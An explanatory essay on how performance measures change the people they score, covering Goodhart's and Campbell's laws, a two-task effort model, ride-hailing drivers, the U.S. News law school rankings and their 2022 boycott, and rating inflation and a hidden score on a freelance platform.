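# How AI-generated performance measures reshape the work and workers they measure

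## What happens when people are measured

An AI-generated performance measure is a score, rate or rank that software computes for someone's work, such as how warmly a call-centre agent spoke or how quickly a warehouse worker packed boxes. Employers use these measures to set pay, assign shifts, coach workers and dismiss them. People who know they will be judged by a measure tend to change what they do, so the measure helps shape the work it is meant to record. Social scientists were studying this effect long before AI, mostly in schools, government offices and factories, and their terms apply to AI-generated measures with little change. The effect also arises in AI development, because developers train many systems on ratings, votes and labels from people who also react to being measured.

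### Reactivity

Reactivity is the change in people's behaviour that comes from measuring, observing or evaluating them. Researchers first treated it as a nuisance. In 1957 the American psychologist Donald Campbell warned that a test given before an experimental treatment can alter the people who take it, so that the researcher credits the treatment with a change the test caused. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports growing evidence that answering questions can change what people think, feel and do, including compelling evidence that answering questions about their own illness can affect people's emotions.

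Large field studies face the same difficulty. In the New Jersey Negative Income Tax Experiment, which began in the late 1960s, some 600 poor families received income support for three years and another 600 did not. The support did not reduce how much people worked. Critics replied that the families knew they were exceptional, because television reporters had interviewed some of them and their equally poor neighbours were getting nothing. They may have worked hard because the public was watching, which would not happen under a permanent national scheme.

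These researchers saw reactivity as contamination because they wanted to know how people behave when nobody is measuring them. A manager who announces a target usually wants people to change their behavior. For *Working with Machines*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) interviewed drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft, whose passengers rate each trip from one to five stars. One driver who wanted "all five's" kept sweets and gum in the car and asked passengers about the music and the air conditioning, which is the kind of reaction the companies want the ratings to produce.

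A problem arises because employers generally want the same number to change how people work and to report truthfully how they work. The philosopher Tuukka Kaidesoja describes the same problem with university rankings in *A theoretical framework for explaining the paradox of university rankings* (2022). The rankings use methods that look scientific, and they provoke reactions that may or may not suit the policymakers who rely on them. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder made such reactions the subject of their study of American law schools.

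### Commensuration and self-fulfilling prophecy

Ranking people requires putting them on one scale. Espeland and Stevens (1998), in *Commensuration as a Social Process*, call this commensuration, which they define as comparing different entities according to a common metric. Lyft, for example, told passengers to consider whether the driver was friendly, safe and a good navigator, and whether they would want to use Lyft again. Passengers combined these judgments into one overall star rating.

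Commensuration combines different measurements into a single score, as when a call center grades agents on call length, politeness and sales together. Under such a grade, a quick, curt agent can outrank a slow, kind one. Someone has to decide how much each measurement counts. Kaidesoja points out that the designers of university rankings choose these weights subjectively, although the published score doesn't show this. The common scale also creates new relations, because everyone on it now ranks above or below everyone else.

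In the interview *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021), Espeland said that the earlier work on reactivity had underplayed how numbers help to produce the thing they measure. For example, a ride-hailing driver's acceptance rate is the number of rides accepted divided by the number of requests received. A taxi driver who picks from a list of open requests has no acceptance rate. The app introduced this measure, and drivers could then be good or bad at it.

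A number can also become true because people act on it. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) described how an initially false belief can prompt new behaviour that makes it true. His invented example is a sound bank in 1932. A rumour of insolvency spreads, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and by the next day the bank has failed. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

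Merton's real concern was racial discrimination. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions, saying they were strikebreakers. Because they were shut out of the unions and many jobs, thousands of Black workers took work from employers whose staff were on strike. Merton's evidence that exclusion led to strikebreaking, rather than the reverse, was that strikebreaking by Black workers virtually disappeared in industries where the unions had admitted them.

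A performance score can create the same loop. Suppose a new worker gets a low score by bad luck, the scheduling software then assigns them worse shifts, and they perform worse on those shifts. In the company's records, the early score will look like a good prediction. Merton called this a "reign of error", because the person who made the false prediction can cite the outcome as proof. To expose the error, someone has to treat the low-scored workers differently, as the unions did, and see whether they still perform worse.

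Merton also noted the reverse, a "suicidal" prophecy that defeats itself, as when a warning of failure makes somebody try harder. The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists several names that later writers gave the basic idea. Machine-learning researchers now study a related effect called performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the population it predicts.

### Proxies, gaming and Goodhart's law

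Most performance measures are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what matters, as call length does for good service and test scores do for learning. People can game a proxy by raising the score without improving what it is meant to reflect, or even while harming it. Lee and colleagues found that some drivers who wanted a break parked between other drivers' cars so that the app would send requests elsewhere. They did not want to switch off the app because they would lose a promotion that guaranteed hourly pay to drivers whose acceptance rate stayed above a threshold. Not every reaction is gaming, and the driver with the sweets may simply have given better rides.

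The best-known statement of the problem comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in the 1970s. He wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The most quoted version is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, *Goodhart's Law*).

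Campbell, the psychologist who had worried about experiments, later argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. Kaidesoja quotes this as Campbell's law. It goes further than Goodhart's sentence, which covers only the loss of information, by including damage to the work.

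Some American police departments in the 1960s judged themselves by the clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick described burglars who got lighter sentences for confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which he believed they had not committed. These confessions raised the clearance rate, so it no longer showed how many crimes the police had solved. They also meant that the burglars who confessed to the most crimes got the lightest punishment.

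Changing a performance measure often replaces one distortion with another. When a government employment office judged staff by the number of cases they handled, staff held quick, ineffective interviews. In offices that instead counted people placed in jobs, staff concentrated on the clients who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help.

Measures can still be useful. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the failure as over-optimization. Using a metric can improve a system, but past some point, optimizing for it further does nothing or does harm. A small model shows this turning point.

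### A worker with two tasks

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published what became the standard model of this problem. In their multitask model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If the employer increases the reward for a measurable task, the worker puts more effort into it and, where the tasks compete for the same time and attention, less into the others.

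Suppose a worker has 100 units of effort to split between speed, *s*, and care, *c*, and the true value of the work is 6√*s* + 8√*c*. Because of the square roots, each extra unit of effort on either task adds less value than the one before. Value is highest when one more unit would add the same amount to either task, which happens when 3/√*s* = 4/√*c*. With *s* + *c* = 100, that gives *s* = 36 and *c* = 64, and the value is 6 × 6 + 8 × 8 = 100.

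If the employer observes only the speed score, 6√*s*, and pays for nothing else, the worker puts all 100 units into speed. The score rises by two thirds, from 36 to 60, while true value falls from 100 to 60.

| Effort on speed | Effort on care | Speed score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| 36 | 64 | 36 | 100 |
| 64 | 36 | 48 | 96 |
| 100 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Score and value rise together between the first two rows. An employer who tested the proxy in that range would find that it worked, and might reasonably attach more money to it. Past 36, every further gain in the score lowers value.

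Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a flat wage can beat a bonus when an important part of the job is hard to measure. A worker who earns the same either way has no reason to refuse a request to split the effort 36 to 64. People on a flat wage may work less, but in this example they could work much less and still produce as much value. With the best split, a total effort of *T* produces a value of 10√*T*, so 36 units are worth 60, as much as 100 units spent entirely on speed. How hard people work without a bonus is an empirical question, and the answer differs between jobs. The model also assumes a worker who cares only about pay and effort, whereas many people take some pride in the unmeasured part of their work.

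### Algorithmic management

Lee and colleagues coined the term "algorithmic management" in their study of Uber and Lyft to describe software that takes over functions of a manager and the institutional arrangements that support it. The term now covers software that assigns, monitors, evaluates or disciplines workers, in place of a manager or alongside one. At Uber and Lyft, software matched drivers with passengers, showed drivers where fares had risen, and tracked each driver's star rating and acceptance rate. This let a few human managers in each city oversee hundreds or thousands of drivers. Drivers whose rating or acceptance rate fell too low risked removal from the platform.

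People react to a number when they can do something about it. One study of ride-hailing drivers drew on interviews with 21 drivers in 13 American cities and 12 passengers, along with 128 forum posts and 132 company posts. Drivers took pride in a rating of 4.98 and feared for their jobs below about 4.7. Some whose ratings were safely above that level stopped worrying, because one bad trip hardly changes an average over a hundred or more. More than half of the drivers did not respond to the display of higher fares, which changed so quickly that a driver could reach the area and find the higher fare gone.

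Every refusal counted equally against a driver's acceptance rate. Women who, for safety, declined nighttime requests from male passengers without photographs were penalized as much as drivers who refused out of convenience. Drivers who wrote to the company to explain a refusal often got no reply.

Knowing how the software worked helped drivers earn more. The longer a driver had been waiting, the further away Lyft looked for passengers. One driver who knew this switched the app off and on at traffic lights to avoid distant requests, while others attributed such requests to errors. The companies explained their assignment rules only in general terms, so the system resembled an opaque score, whose formula is hidden from the people being scored. Drivers on the forums could help one another raise their ratings, but they mostly offered sympathy about how the software assigned rides.

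This is good evidence that people can react in these ways, but only weak evidence of how common the reactions are. Nineteen of the 21 drivers drove part-time, all had answered advertisements, and they were describing their own behaviour.

Passengers gave the star ratings, and the software only averaged them. AI can now make the judgement as well. A call-centre supervisor has time to listen to a few calls a month, whereas software can grade every call at little extra cost. This has an advantage for workers, because a score based on thousands of calls depends less on luck than one based on five. But it also means that workers are assessed all day, and Lee and colleagues already suspected that drivers found it stressful to answer for every ride.

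The larger change is that AI can score language and tone. Older systems counted what was easy to count, which in the model is speed, and left the rest to a supervisor's judgement. Software that grades how an agent spoke might also measure care, and even a partial measure could help a lot. If the employer pays on 6√*s* + 4.5√*c*, which gives care just over half its proper weight, the worker chooses 64 units of speed and 36 of care, and value recovers from 60 to 96.

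That result assumes that only real care raises the care score. Suppose instead that the score rises with phrases that sound caring but do nothing for the customer, and that the software does not detect care itself. Effort *p* on such phrases adds 8√*p* to the score. The worker now puts 36 units of effort into speed, 64 into phrases and none into care. The total score is 100, the same as the ideal split would have earned under an accurate measure, but the true value is 36, below the 60 that the crude speed bonus produced. To tell the two situations apart, the employer has to check the score against separate evidence, such as whether the customer had to call again.

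## Law schools under the U.S. News rankings

U.S. News & World Report produces the best-known ranking of American law schools without AI, scoring each school by a weighted sum of about a dozen statistics, with fixed weights. Espeland and Sauder used this ranking to work out how a public measure changes the institutions it describes, and later researchers applied their framework to algorithmic scores. The case is also easier to follow than most because U.S. News publishes its weights and changed them sharply in 2023, so one can compare the incentives that schools face under two formulas.

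### The study and the formula

*Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007) draws on 136 interviews, most with deans, other administrators and professors. Espeland and Sauder interviewed in two waves, spoke to people from 70 of the roughly 190 accredited law schools, and visited seven schools. Such interviews are good evidence of how people explain their decisions but weaker evidence of how much the rankings caused, because U.S. News ranked nearly every school and left no comparison group. Deans may also find it convenient to blame the rankings for unpopular choices.

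At the time, 40% of a school's score came from its reputation. U.S. News sent one survey to legal academics and another to lawyers and judges, asking them to rate each school from 1 to 5. Another 25% came from selectivity, which combined the acceptance rate, students' college grades and their scores on the law school admission test (LSAT). Placement, meaning graduates' jobs and their success on the bar exam that licenses lawyers, made up 20%. The last 15% came from faculty resources, including spending per student and students per teacher.

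### How a rank comes true

Espeland and Sauder found four ways a rank could create the differences it was supposed to record. The most direct was through the reactions of people outside the schools. A tenth of a point on one criterion could change a school's rank or drop it into a lower tier, and applicants and employers treated the change as real. *Rating the Rankings* (2009) quotes a second-year law student who defined a prestigious school by naming the magazine. If strong applicants choose the school ranked 20th over a nearly equal school ranked 25th, the higher-ranked school will actually have better students a year later, and its selectivity score will go up.

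The reputation surveys, which produced the largest item in the ranking formula, fed old ranks into new ones. Hardly anyone knows 190 law schools well, so a professor in Ohio who has to rate a school in Oregon may know little about it beyond its rank the year before. If the professor relies on that rank, it becomes part of the school's new reputation score.

Universities also used the ranking when they divided money among their departments. A law school that had risen, or that promised to rise, had a stronger case for a larger budget. Because the formula included spending per student, the extra money raised the school's score whether or not it was spent well.

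The slowest process was schools' conformity to the ranking formula, which implicitly defined a good law school as one with high test scores, plenty of money and a national reputation. A school that existed to train local students, or people with jobs and families, got no credit for doing so. If it shifted its spending and admissions towards the national model, the ranking described it more accurately, because the school had changed to match the formula.

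All of this happened even though most educators thought the magazine's methods were poor. A dean only had to expect that applicants, alumni and the university president would act on the list. Similarly, the depositors in Merton's bank believed a false rumour, but even a depositor who knows that the bank is sound has a reason to withdraw before everyone else does.

### Putting every school on one list

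Commensuration, the measurement of different qualities on a single scale, changed what administrators paid attention to. Schools that had mostly compared themselves with their neighbours now had an exact national rank. Administrators studied rivals' figures and looked for the cause of every small change in their own. Spending on qualities that U.S. News did not count, such as teaching quality, became harder to defend in budget meetings.

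A rank is also relative, so a school can improve its teaching, test scores and job placements and still fall if its competitors improve more. Under an absolute standard, a school could decide it was good enough and turn to something else, but in a ranking it would fall behind schools that kept improving.

The order of law schools in a ranking depends heavily on the weight given to each criterion. Jeffrey Stake, a law professor at Indiana University, built an online "Ranking Game" that let users set their own weights, including one for having a Tibetan restaurant within 600 metres. Cooley Law School in Michigan published a ranking that emphasised library size. *The Decline & Fall of the U.S. News Rankings* (Frye and Ryan, 2025) recounts that critics accused the school of choosing criteria that favoured itself.

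### Money, work and gaming

Espeland and Sauder sorted schools' reactions into three groups: moving resources, redefining work and gaming the numbers.

Many schools spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on glossy brochures to advertise themselves to the professors and administrators at other schools who filled in the reputation surveys. Administrators told Espeland and Sauder that the money would have been better spent on scholarships, salaries or lower tuition, but that they could not risk a drop in rank. Most also admitted that they rarely read the brochures they received, and one dean put them directly in the recycling.

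Schools also shifted scholarship money from applicants with financial need to those with high test scores, even though the poorer applicants might have been unable to attend without it. This is an example of the multitask problem, because U.S. News counted test scores in its rankings but did not count aid to students who needed it.

The work changed most in admissions and careers offices. Admissions officers had always been able to weigh a weak test score against an interesting career or a difficult childhood. Once the class's median score counted towards the school's rank, officers could see that each such admission counted against it. Careers staff spent much more time tracking down every graduate to find out whether they had a job. This made the placement figures more accurate, which helped applicants, but it left staff less time to advise students and talk to employers.

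Some careers staff described a conflict of interest in advising students. A student with one offer might do better to wait for another, but might then still be unemployed on the day the school had to report its figures. Staff whose placement numbers did not improve could lose their own jobs.

Some schools gamed the numbers by moving students with low test scores into part-time or evening programmes, which the selectivity figures excluded. In a full-time class of 200, for example, the median score lies between those of the 100th and 101st students, counting from the top. If the school moves the 20 lowest scorers to the evening programme, the median shifts to between the scores of the 90th and 91st, and the school looks more selective while teaching the same 200 people.

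Other schools encouraged or even required professors to take leave in spring, because U.S. News measured the student-teacher ratio in the autumn. Undergraduate colleges used similar tricks. One raised its share of alumni who gave by offering new graduates a five-dollar sandwich voucher in return for a one-dollar donation.

The boundary between these groups is not always clear. A merit scholarship is a transfer of resources, but a school that awards it only to raise its median has come close to gaming. The classification is more useful for showing that open cheating was a small part of what schools did. Most of the changes Espeland and Sauder described were lawful, and an administrator could defend each as a sensible response to the situation.

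### The defence, and evidence against the theory

Defenders of the ranking say that it made public what insiders already knew. Most applicants, unlike a lawyer's child in New York, could not ask around about which schools led to good jobs. Above the Law (2025), a legal news site, credits U.S. News with "democratizing insider knowledge". Frye and Ryan add that insiders learned from the ranking too, because professors and judges had opinions about law schools but did not know for certain what the others thought until U.S. News surveyed them.

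The same 14 schools held the top 14 places from the first ranking in 1990 until 2022, with three tiny exceptions, according to an analysis by Duke law professor Stuart Benjamin on TaxProf Blog in 2026. This stability fits the defence of the rankings and the theory of self-fulfilling prophecy equally well. Real differences in quality would last, but a rank that attracts good students and money would also keep a school where it was.

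A change in the formula gives a better test, because it moves ranks for reasons unrelated to what academics think of a school. If survey respondents mostly copy the list, their ratings should follow the new ranks. The 2025–26 figures in Tipping the Scales' *Major Changes Across New US News Law School Ranking* suggest that ratings of famous schools, at least, do not follow quickly. Harvard was sixth overall but tied for first among academics, with a score of 4.7 out of 5, and Columbia was tenth overall but fourth among academics. Three years may be too short for reputations to shift, and respondents have plenty of other information about Harvard. The effect of rank on reputation should be strongest for schools in the middle of the list, because respondents know much less about them.

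Frye and Ryan tested the claim about applicants directly. They built an index that scored every school's entering class for each year from 2014 to 2023, using the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of both its test scores and its college grades. They reasoned that strong applicants can choose between schools, so the schools with the strongest classes are the ones applicants prefer. They then compared each school's rise or fall in U.S. News with its rise or fall on this index a year later.

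If applicants followed the ranking, their choices should have tracked changes in schools' ranks, but they hardly did. For changes in rank between 2014 and 2021, the correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.09, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Frye and Ryan concluded that applicants largely ignore changes in rank and that law schools could safely ignore them too.

The first conclusion is stronger than the second. A school that falls in the ranking can keep its test scores up by offering bigger scholarships, so the index stays level while the ranking costs the school money. That would be the reaction Espeland and Sauder described. Frye and Ryan's earlier work also ranked schools in an order similar to U.S. News's, so applicants may care whether a school is 10th or 60th without caring whether it is 31st or 34th. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that every small drop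 brings a weaker class the next year, and deans may have feared small drops more than they needed to.

### Why schools could not ignore it

In *The Discipline of Rankings* (2009), Sauder and Espeland asked why law schools had failed to shield their real work from the rankings. Organisations often satisfy outside demands only on paper, as when a company writes a policy that nobody follows, so many sociologists of organisations would have predicted a milder response. Sauder and Espeland drew on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who argued that people under constant observation begin to police themselves.

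In their account, the ranking influenced schools partly through surveillance. Anyone could look up a school's position at any time, so deans faced constant scrutiny instead of an occasional inspection. The ranking also set a norm by measuring how far each school was from those above it, and administrators came to judge themselves by that distance. They did so out of anxiety, but also because they enjoyed rising, and a school that celebrates a gain finds it hard to dismiss the next loss. Even administrators who resisted were drawn in, because they had to learn the formula in detail before they could outwit it.

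In their book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), Espeland and Sauder point to a number of deans and administrators who lost their jobs after missing expectations in the rankings. One dean in the book compared the rankings to a cockroach infestation, and another's remark became the headline of Above the Law's *The Real Reason Law School Deans Want Al-Qaeda To Attack U.S. News* (2016).

The lack of a serious rival to U.S. News made the effects of its rankings on law schools worse. Half a dozen prominent publications rank business schools, and their rankings differ, so a business school can emphasise the one that suits it best, and a random dip in any one ranking matters less. Espeland and Sauder therefore suggested, with some reluctance, that law schools might benefit from more rankings. They were less hopeful about improving the ranking method, since any change in a ranking helps some schools and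 hurts others.

### The boycott and the new formula

In November 2022 Yale, which had led every U.S. News law school ranking, announced that it would stop supplying data to the magazine. Harvard did the same that day. Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, called the rankings "profoundly flawed". Bloomberg's *Law School Boycott of U.S. News Ranking Is a Big Nothing Burger* reported that eleven of the top 14 schools had left by the time New York University withdrew, while Chicago and Cornell stayed and Virginia had not decided. TaxProf Blog's *Updated U.S. News Law School Rankings Boycott Scorecard* counted 42 schools in February 2023, and Lat's *The New U.S. News Rankings* later put the total above 60.

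The schools' complaints closely matched what Espeland and Sauder had described 15 years earlier. ABA Journal's *More top law schools boycott US News rankings* reports that the schools objected to test scores and college grades making up 20% of the score, which encouraged them to spend financial aid on high scorers. They said the magazine's debt figures ignored their loan-forgiveness programmes. They also complained that U.S. News did not count graduates on school-funded public-interest fellowships as employed, so a school hurt its own rank if it paid a graduate to spend a year at a legal aid office.

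Leaving the rankings was easiest for schools that employers already knew well. Some schools just below the top 14 said they could not easily leave, according to a New York Times article excerpted on TaxProf Blog (2022). A public ranking is more useful to a school that is improving, because outsiders learn about the improvement from the ranking.

U.S. News kept the boycotting schools in its ranking by using data that schools already had to report to their accreditor, the American Bar Association. It also kept sending out its own reputation surveys. In January 2023, it wrote to deans to announce a new formula. ABA Journal's *US News changes its rankings system amid boycotts* reports that the formula would give less weight to reputation, more weight to jobs and bar results, and full credit for school-funded fellowships. U.S. News also dropped spending per student and student debt from the formula.

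The table compares the formula that Espeland and Sauder studied with the 2026 formula. The 2026 weights come from Above the Law's *End of an Era* (2026).

| Part of the score | 2007 study | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation surveys | 40% | 25% |
| Test scores, grades and acceptance rate | 25% | 10% |
| Jobs and bar exam results | 20% | 58% |
| Faculty and library resources | 15% | 7% |

U.S. News had changed its rankings in response to each of the three complaints. For example, it had cut the weight of test scores and college grades from 20% of the score to 9%. Dan Lee, an admissions consultant quoted in The Harvard Crimson, said the schools had in effect bargained collectively with the magazine. Espeland and Sauder had concentrated on how schools adapt to a measure, but in this case the schools, or at least the most prestigious of them, got the measure changed.

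Commentators disagree about whether the new ranking is better. Above the Law argues that the boycott made it less meaningful. Benjamin notes that spending per student had been easy to manipulate and that U.S. News replaced it with more objective figures. Those figures also vary more from year to year, so schools' ranks now change much more. In April 2026 Yale fell to joint second behind Stanford, and the law schools of Miami and Louisville each rose 22 places, according to ABA Journal's *Stanford tops latest US News law school rankings* (2026). Frye and Ryan suspect that U.S. News wanted this volatility, because a school has no reason to worry about a rank that never changes. They offer no direct evidence of that motive, and the switch to public data adequately explains the volatility.

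### How schools responded

Jobs ten months after graduation now make up a third of the score, so school-funded jobs are the obvious place to look for new reactions from schools. NALP (2015), from the association that tracks legal employment, covers the graduating classes of 2011 to 2014. The number of school-funded jobs fell from 1,735 to 1,445 over those years, but the share that were full-time and long-term rose from 8.1% to 59.5%, or from about 140 jobs to about 860. U.S. News was giving these long-term jobs full credit at the time.

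U.S. News then stopped giving school-funded jobs full credit. In the next figures, long-term school-funded jobs that required a law licence fell by 52%, from 831 to 398, according to Above the Law's *Law Schools And The Cynicism Of Disappearing Jobs* (2016). The American Bar Association had also begun counting any job that paid under $40,000 a year as short-term, however long it lasted. In the University of St. Thomas' *Changes in Reporting and Classifying of Law-School-Funded Positions*, law professor Jerome Organ attributed part of the fall to such rule changes. But the total, which includes short-term jobs and so is unaffected by relabelling, also fell by a third, from 1,015 to 675. Schools probably did cut some fellowships because of the ranking, but fewer than the 52% fall suggests.

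U.S. News restored the full credit in 2023. In *Perhaps the most valuable legal education job in the new USNWR rankings* (Excess of Democracy, 2023), Derek Muller, a law professor at Notre Dame, examined the ten schools he expected to lead on employment. Between 97.8% and 99.4% of their graduates had outcomes that earned full credit, a spread of 1.6 percentage points. In a class of 200, one graduate changes the rate by half a percentage point.

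The schools with those nearly identical figures sent their graduates into very different careers. Northwestern sent 71% to firms with more than 100 lawyers, and Texas A&M sent 12%. Yale itself paid for the jobs of 12% of its graduates, and half of those jobs required a law licence. U.S. News gave all these outcomes the same credit, so an applicant who wanted to work at a large firm would learn little from the employment score.

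Muller argued that schools now had a strong incentive to spend more on careers offices and to reconsider how they classified and funded jobs, and that they might even choose applicants partly for how employable they looked. He was reasoning from the formula, and said he did not know whether schools were hiring more careers staff. Later evidence comes mostly from individual schools. The Law Reporters' *Cornell, Duke and NYU Lead 2025 US Law School Hiring Rankings* reports that Cornell paid for six of its 2025 graduates' jobs, up from one the year before, which helped its employment rate. Five jobs would be 2.5 percentage points in a class of 200, more than the whole spread among Muller's ten schools. The graduates may have badly wanted those jobs, and the figures alone don't show whether Cornell funded them to help graduates or to improve its ranking.

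According to the same source, the employment figures can be misleading. A record 83% of the class of 2025 found jobs that required a law licence, but the class had 2,713 fewer people than the one before, and the number in full-time, long-term jobs of this kind fell by more than 1,700. A careers office could have reported a higher percentage that year without getting any better at its work.

Texas A&M shows how one rise in rank might lead to another under the new formula. It had the highest employment figure of Muller's ten schools, and it climbed from 46th to 22nd in four years. Deese (2026), in *Texas A&M Law's rise turns Fort Worth into unlikely legal education boomtown*, reports that the school is expanding its campus and attracting prominent professors and donors. If they came because of the rank, this is the process Espeland and Sauder described, in which outsiders give a school the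 quality its rank already implied. But a school that was already investing heavily would both rise in rank and attract better professors, so the order of events does not show whether the rank attracted them.

The boycott may have lowered the ranking's prestige, but schools are still subject to it. In a 2026 survey by the test-preparation company Kaplan, 58% of law school admissions officers said the rankings had lost prestige in the previous couple of years, compared with 51% in 2023. For the 2026 edition, 157 of the 198 accredited schools answered the magazine's questionnaire. U.S. News ranked schools that had boycotted it alongside the rest, and their deans could still use the published weights to estimate how much one more employed graduate would raise their school's score.

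## Freelancers scored by a secret formula

Law school deans could plan around the U.S. News rankings because the magazine published its weights. Freelancers on one of the largest online labour platforms could also see how their scores were calculated, until the platform replaced an open average of client ratings with a score whose formula it kept secret. The organisational researcher Hatim Rahman studied the change for *The Invisible Cage* (2021), using more than three years of interviews, archival records and observation as a registered user.

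On this kind of platform, clients post jobs such as designing a logo or developing software, and freelancers around the world apply. The client is usually hiring a stranger, so past ratings matter a great deal. Rahman gives the platform a pseudonym, but *Algorithms and their Affordances* (Bellesia, Mattarelli and Bertolotti, 2023) describes the freelancers in his study as Upwork workers.

### How five stars became normal

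Under the original system, a client who ended a job rated the freelancer from 1 to 5 on skills, quality, availability, punctuality, communication and cooperation. Skills and quality counted for 20% each and the other four items for 15% each. The platform then averaged the freelancer's scores across jobs, giving more weight to the more valuable ones. Both *Expanding the Locus of Resistance* (Cameron and Rahman) and *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) list these six items. The second is an economics paper about a large, unnamed labour platform that is probably the same one.

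The average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of jobs that earned a perfect five rose from 33% at the start of the data to 85% by the end. Ratings also rose in four other marketplaces, including one for renting homes.

Higher ratings might reflect better work, either because freelancers improved or because the platform got better at matching them with clients. To find out, Filippas and colleagues compared the public ratings with other signs of what clients thought.

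Clients criticised freelancers more often in private than in public. The platform asked clients whether they would hire the freelancer again for a similar job, and promised not to show the answer to freelancers or other clients. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public during the same period. Of the clients who would definitely not rehire the freelancer, 28% still gave four stars or more in public. Almost no clients praised a freelancer privately while criticising them publicly.

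In June 2014 the platform changed the private question to a score from 0 to 10. Over the next eight months the average private score fell while the average public rating for the same jobs rose slightly, so better work cannot easily explain the rise in public ratings.

The written reviews covered a longer period. Filippas and colleagues trained a model on early reviews to predict the star rating from the text. Between 2006 and 2016 the average rating rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars, but the model predicted an average of only 4.25 from the text of the 2016 reviews. By this estimate, about two thirds of the rise came from clients lowering their standards. Clients who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

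The exact share is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributed at least 35–45% of the rise to lower standards. Written praise may also have become more generous over time, in which case the method understates the inflation.

### Why clients stopped giving low ratings

Clients had little to gain from giving an honest low rating. The platform revealed both sides' ratings at the same time, so the freelancer could not retaliate with a bad rating, but could still complain or refuse to help later. Many clients may also have been reluctant to damage someone's livelihood over one disappointing job.

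Filippas and colleagues express this as a rule. Let *b* be the benefit a client gets from telling the truth, Δ*w* the future pay a freelancer loses by getting a bad rating instead of a good one, and *c* the fraction of that loss the client feels. After a bad job, the client rates the freelancer honestly only if *b* is greater than *c* × Δ*w*. The client will therefore be honest if a bad rating wouldn't reduce the freelancer's future pay, but ratings matter to freelancers because they affect future work.

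An example shows how the information disappears. Suppose half of all freelancers are strong and do good work on 90% of jobs, while the other half are weak and do good work on 50%. If each group does 100 jobs, 140 go well and 60 go badly. Suppose also that clients always give a good rating when a job goes well.

| Dissatisfied clients who give a good rating anyway | Good ratings | Chance that a freelancer with a good rating is strong | Chance that a freelancer with a bad rating is strong |
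|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 64% | 17% |
| Half | 170 | 56% | 17% |
| All | 200 | 50% | No bad ratings |

In the last row, half of the freelancers with good ratings are strong, the same share as among all freelancers, so the next client learns nothing from a good rating. In the middle row, the few remaining bad ratings are still honest, so they still count heavily against the freelancers who get them. This gives a considerate client a reason not to give another.

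With only two possible ratings, the penalty for a bad one shrinks as more clients lie, because a good rating is worth less. The steady rise on the real platform depends on its longer scale. Four stars was above average in 2007 and well below it by 2016, so a client who kept giving four stars did freelancers more and more harm. Clients who wanted to avoid this had to give higher ratings, which raised the average again.

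Freelancers also rated clients. Cameron and Rahman heard that freelancers always gave perfect scores, to show future clients that they were easy to work with. These scores were also of little use to freelancers, who could not sort clients by rating.

In March 2015 the platform announced that it would show each freelancer's average private score on their profile, updating it only after five new scores so that freelancers usually could not tell who had given which. The change helps to show what clients were worried about. If they feared only retaliation, they could have stayed candid, because they were still nearly anonymous, whereas if they disliked harming freelancers, their private scores should have gone up.

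The scores began rising immediately, while the written reviews hardly changed in tone. On average, the gap between the private score and the score predicted from the text grew by 0.13 points on the ten-point scale. That is a small shift, but in the best-fitting estimate the gap was still widening by about 0.01 points a month. Filippas and colleagues take this as evidence that clients felt guilty about harming freelancers. They also mention that freelancers may have told clients that the private score now mattered, or offered to fix problems in exchange for a higher score.

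### The hidden score

A rating that nearly everyone has is little help in choosing whom to hire. Rahman found that the platform introduced its new algorithm to separate freelancers whose ratings had become almost identical. Gaskell writes in *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work* that the change sharply reduced the number of freelancers with top scores.

Bellesia and colleagues interviewed 66 freelancers on a platform they call GigStars, which uses a score of this kind. The platform shows each freelancer's success as a percentage, calculated from clients' public stars and from private answers the freelancer never sees. GigStars discloses that having several long contracts open at once and finishing jobs without feedback both lower the score, but it doesn't say by how much.

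Freelancers could therefore see their score move without knowing why. In a post for the website Marxist Sociology, Rahman describes people finishing jobs that seemed to have gone equally well, yet some scores went up, some went down and others stayed the same. The platform offered no appeal and no further explanation. One of its most successful freelancers compared it to getting a grade in a class without knowing what the teacher was marking.

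Rahman's freelancers felt pressure to improve their scores but could not identify the criteria. When they thought they had worked out a rule, the algorithm changed or another freelancer reported the opposite experience. This differs from the usual account of reactivity, in which people learn what a measure rewards and do more of it.

Even a stable formula would be hard to work out from one person's results. Suppose the score is the percentage of satisfied clients over 20 jobs, and a freelancer satisfies 90% of clients on average. The freelancer then starts doing extra work for free, which raises that average to 95%. There is a 39% chance that, by luck, the next 20 jobs will produce the same score as the previous 20 or a lower one. If the extra work made no difference, there would also be a 39% chance of a higher score. Many freelancers who judged their habits by the score would therefore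 drop ones that worked or keep ones that did nothing.

In *Invisible cages* (2019), the dissertation that preceded the article, Rahman called this "superstitious reactivity", because people could never verify whether their actions had affected their success. Gaskell quotes Rahman as being surprised that the best and most experienced freelancers were not necessarily any better at understanding the algorithm, and that even people whose scores had not changed were on edge.

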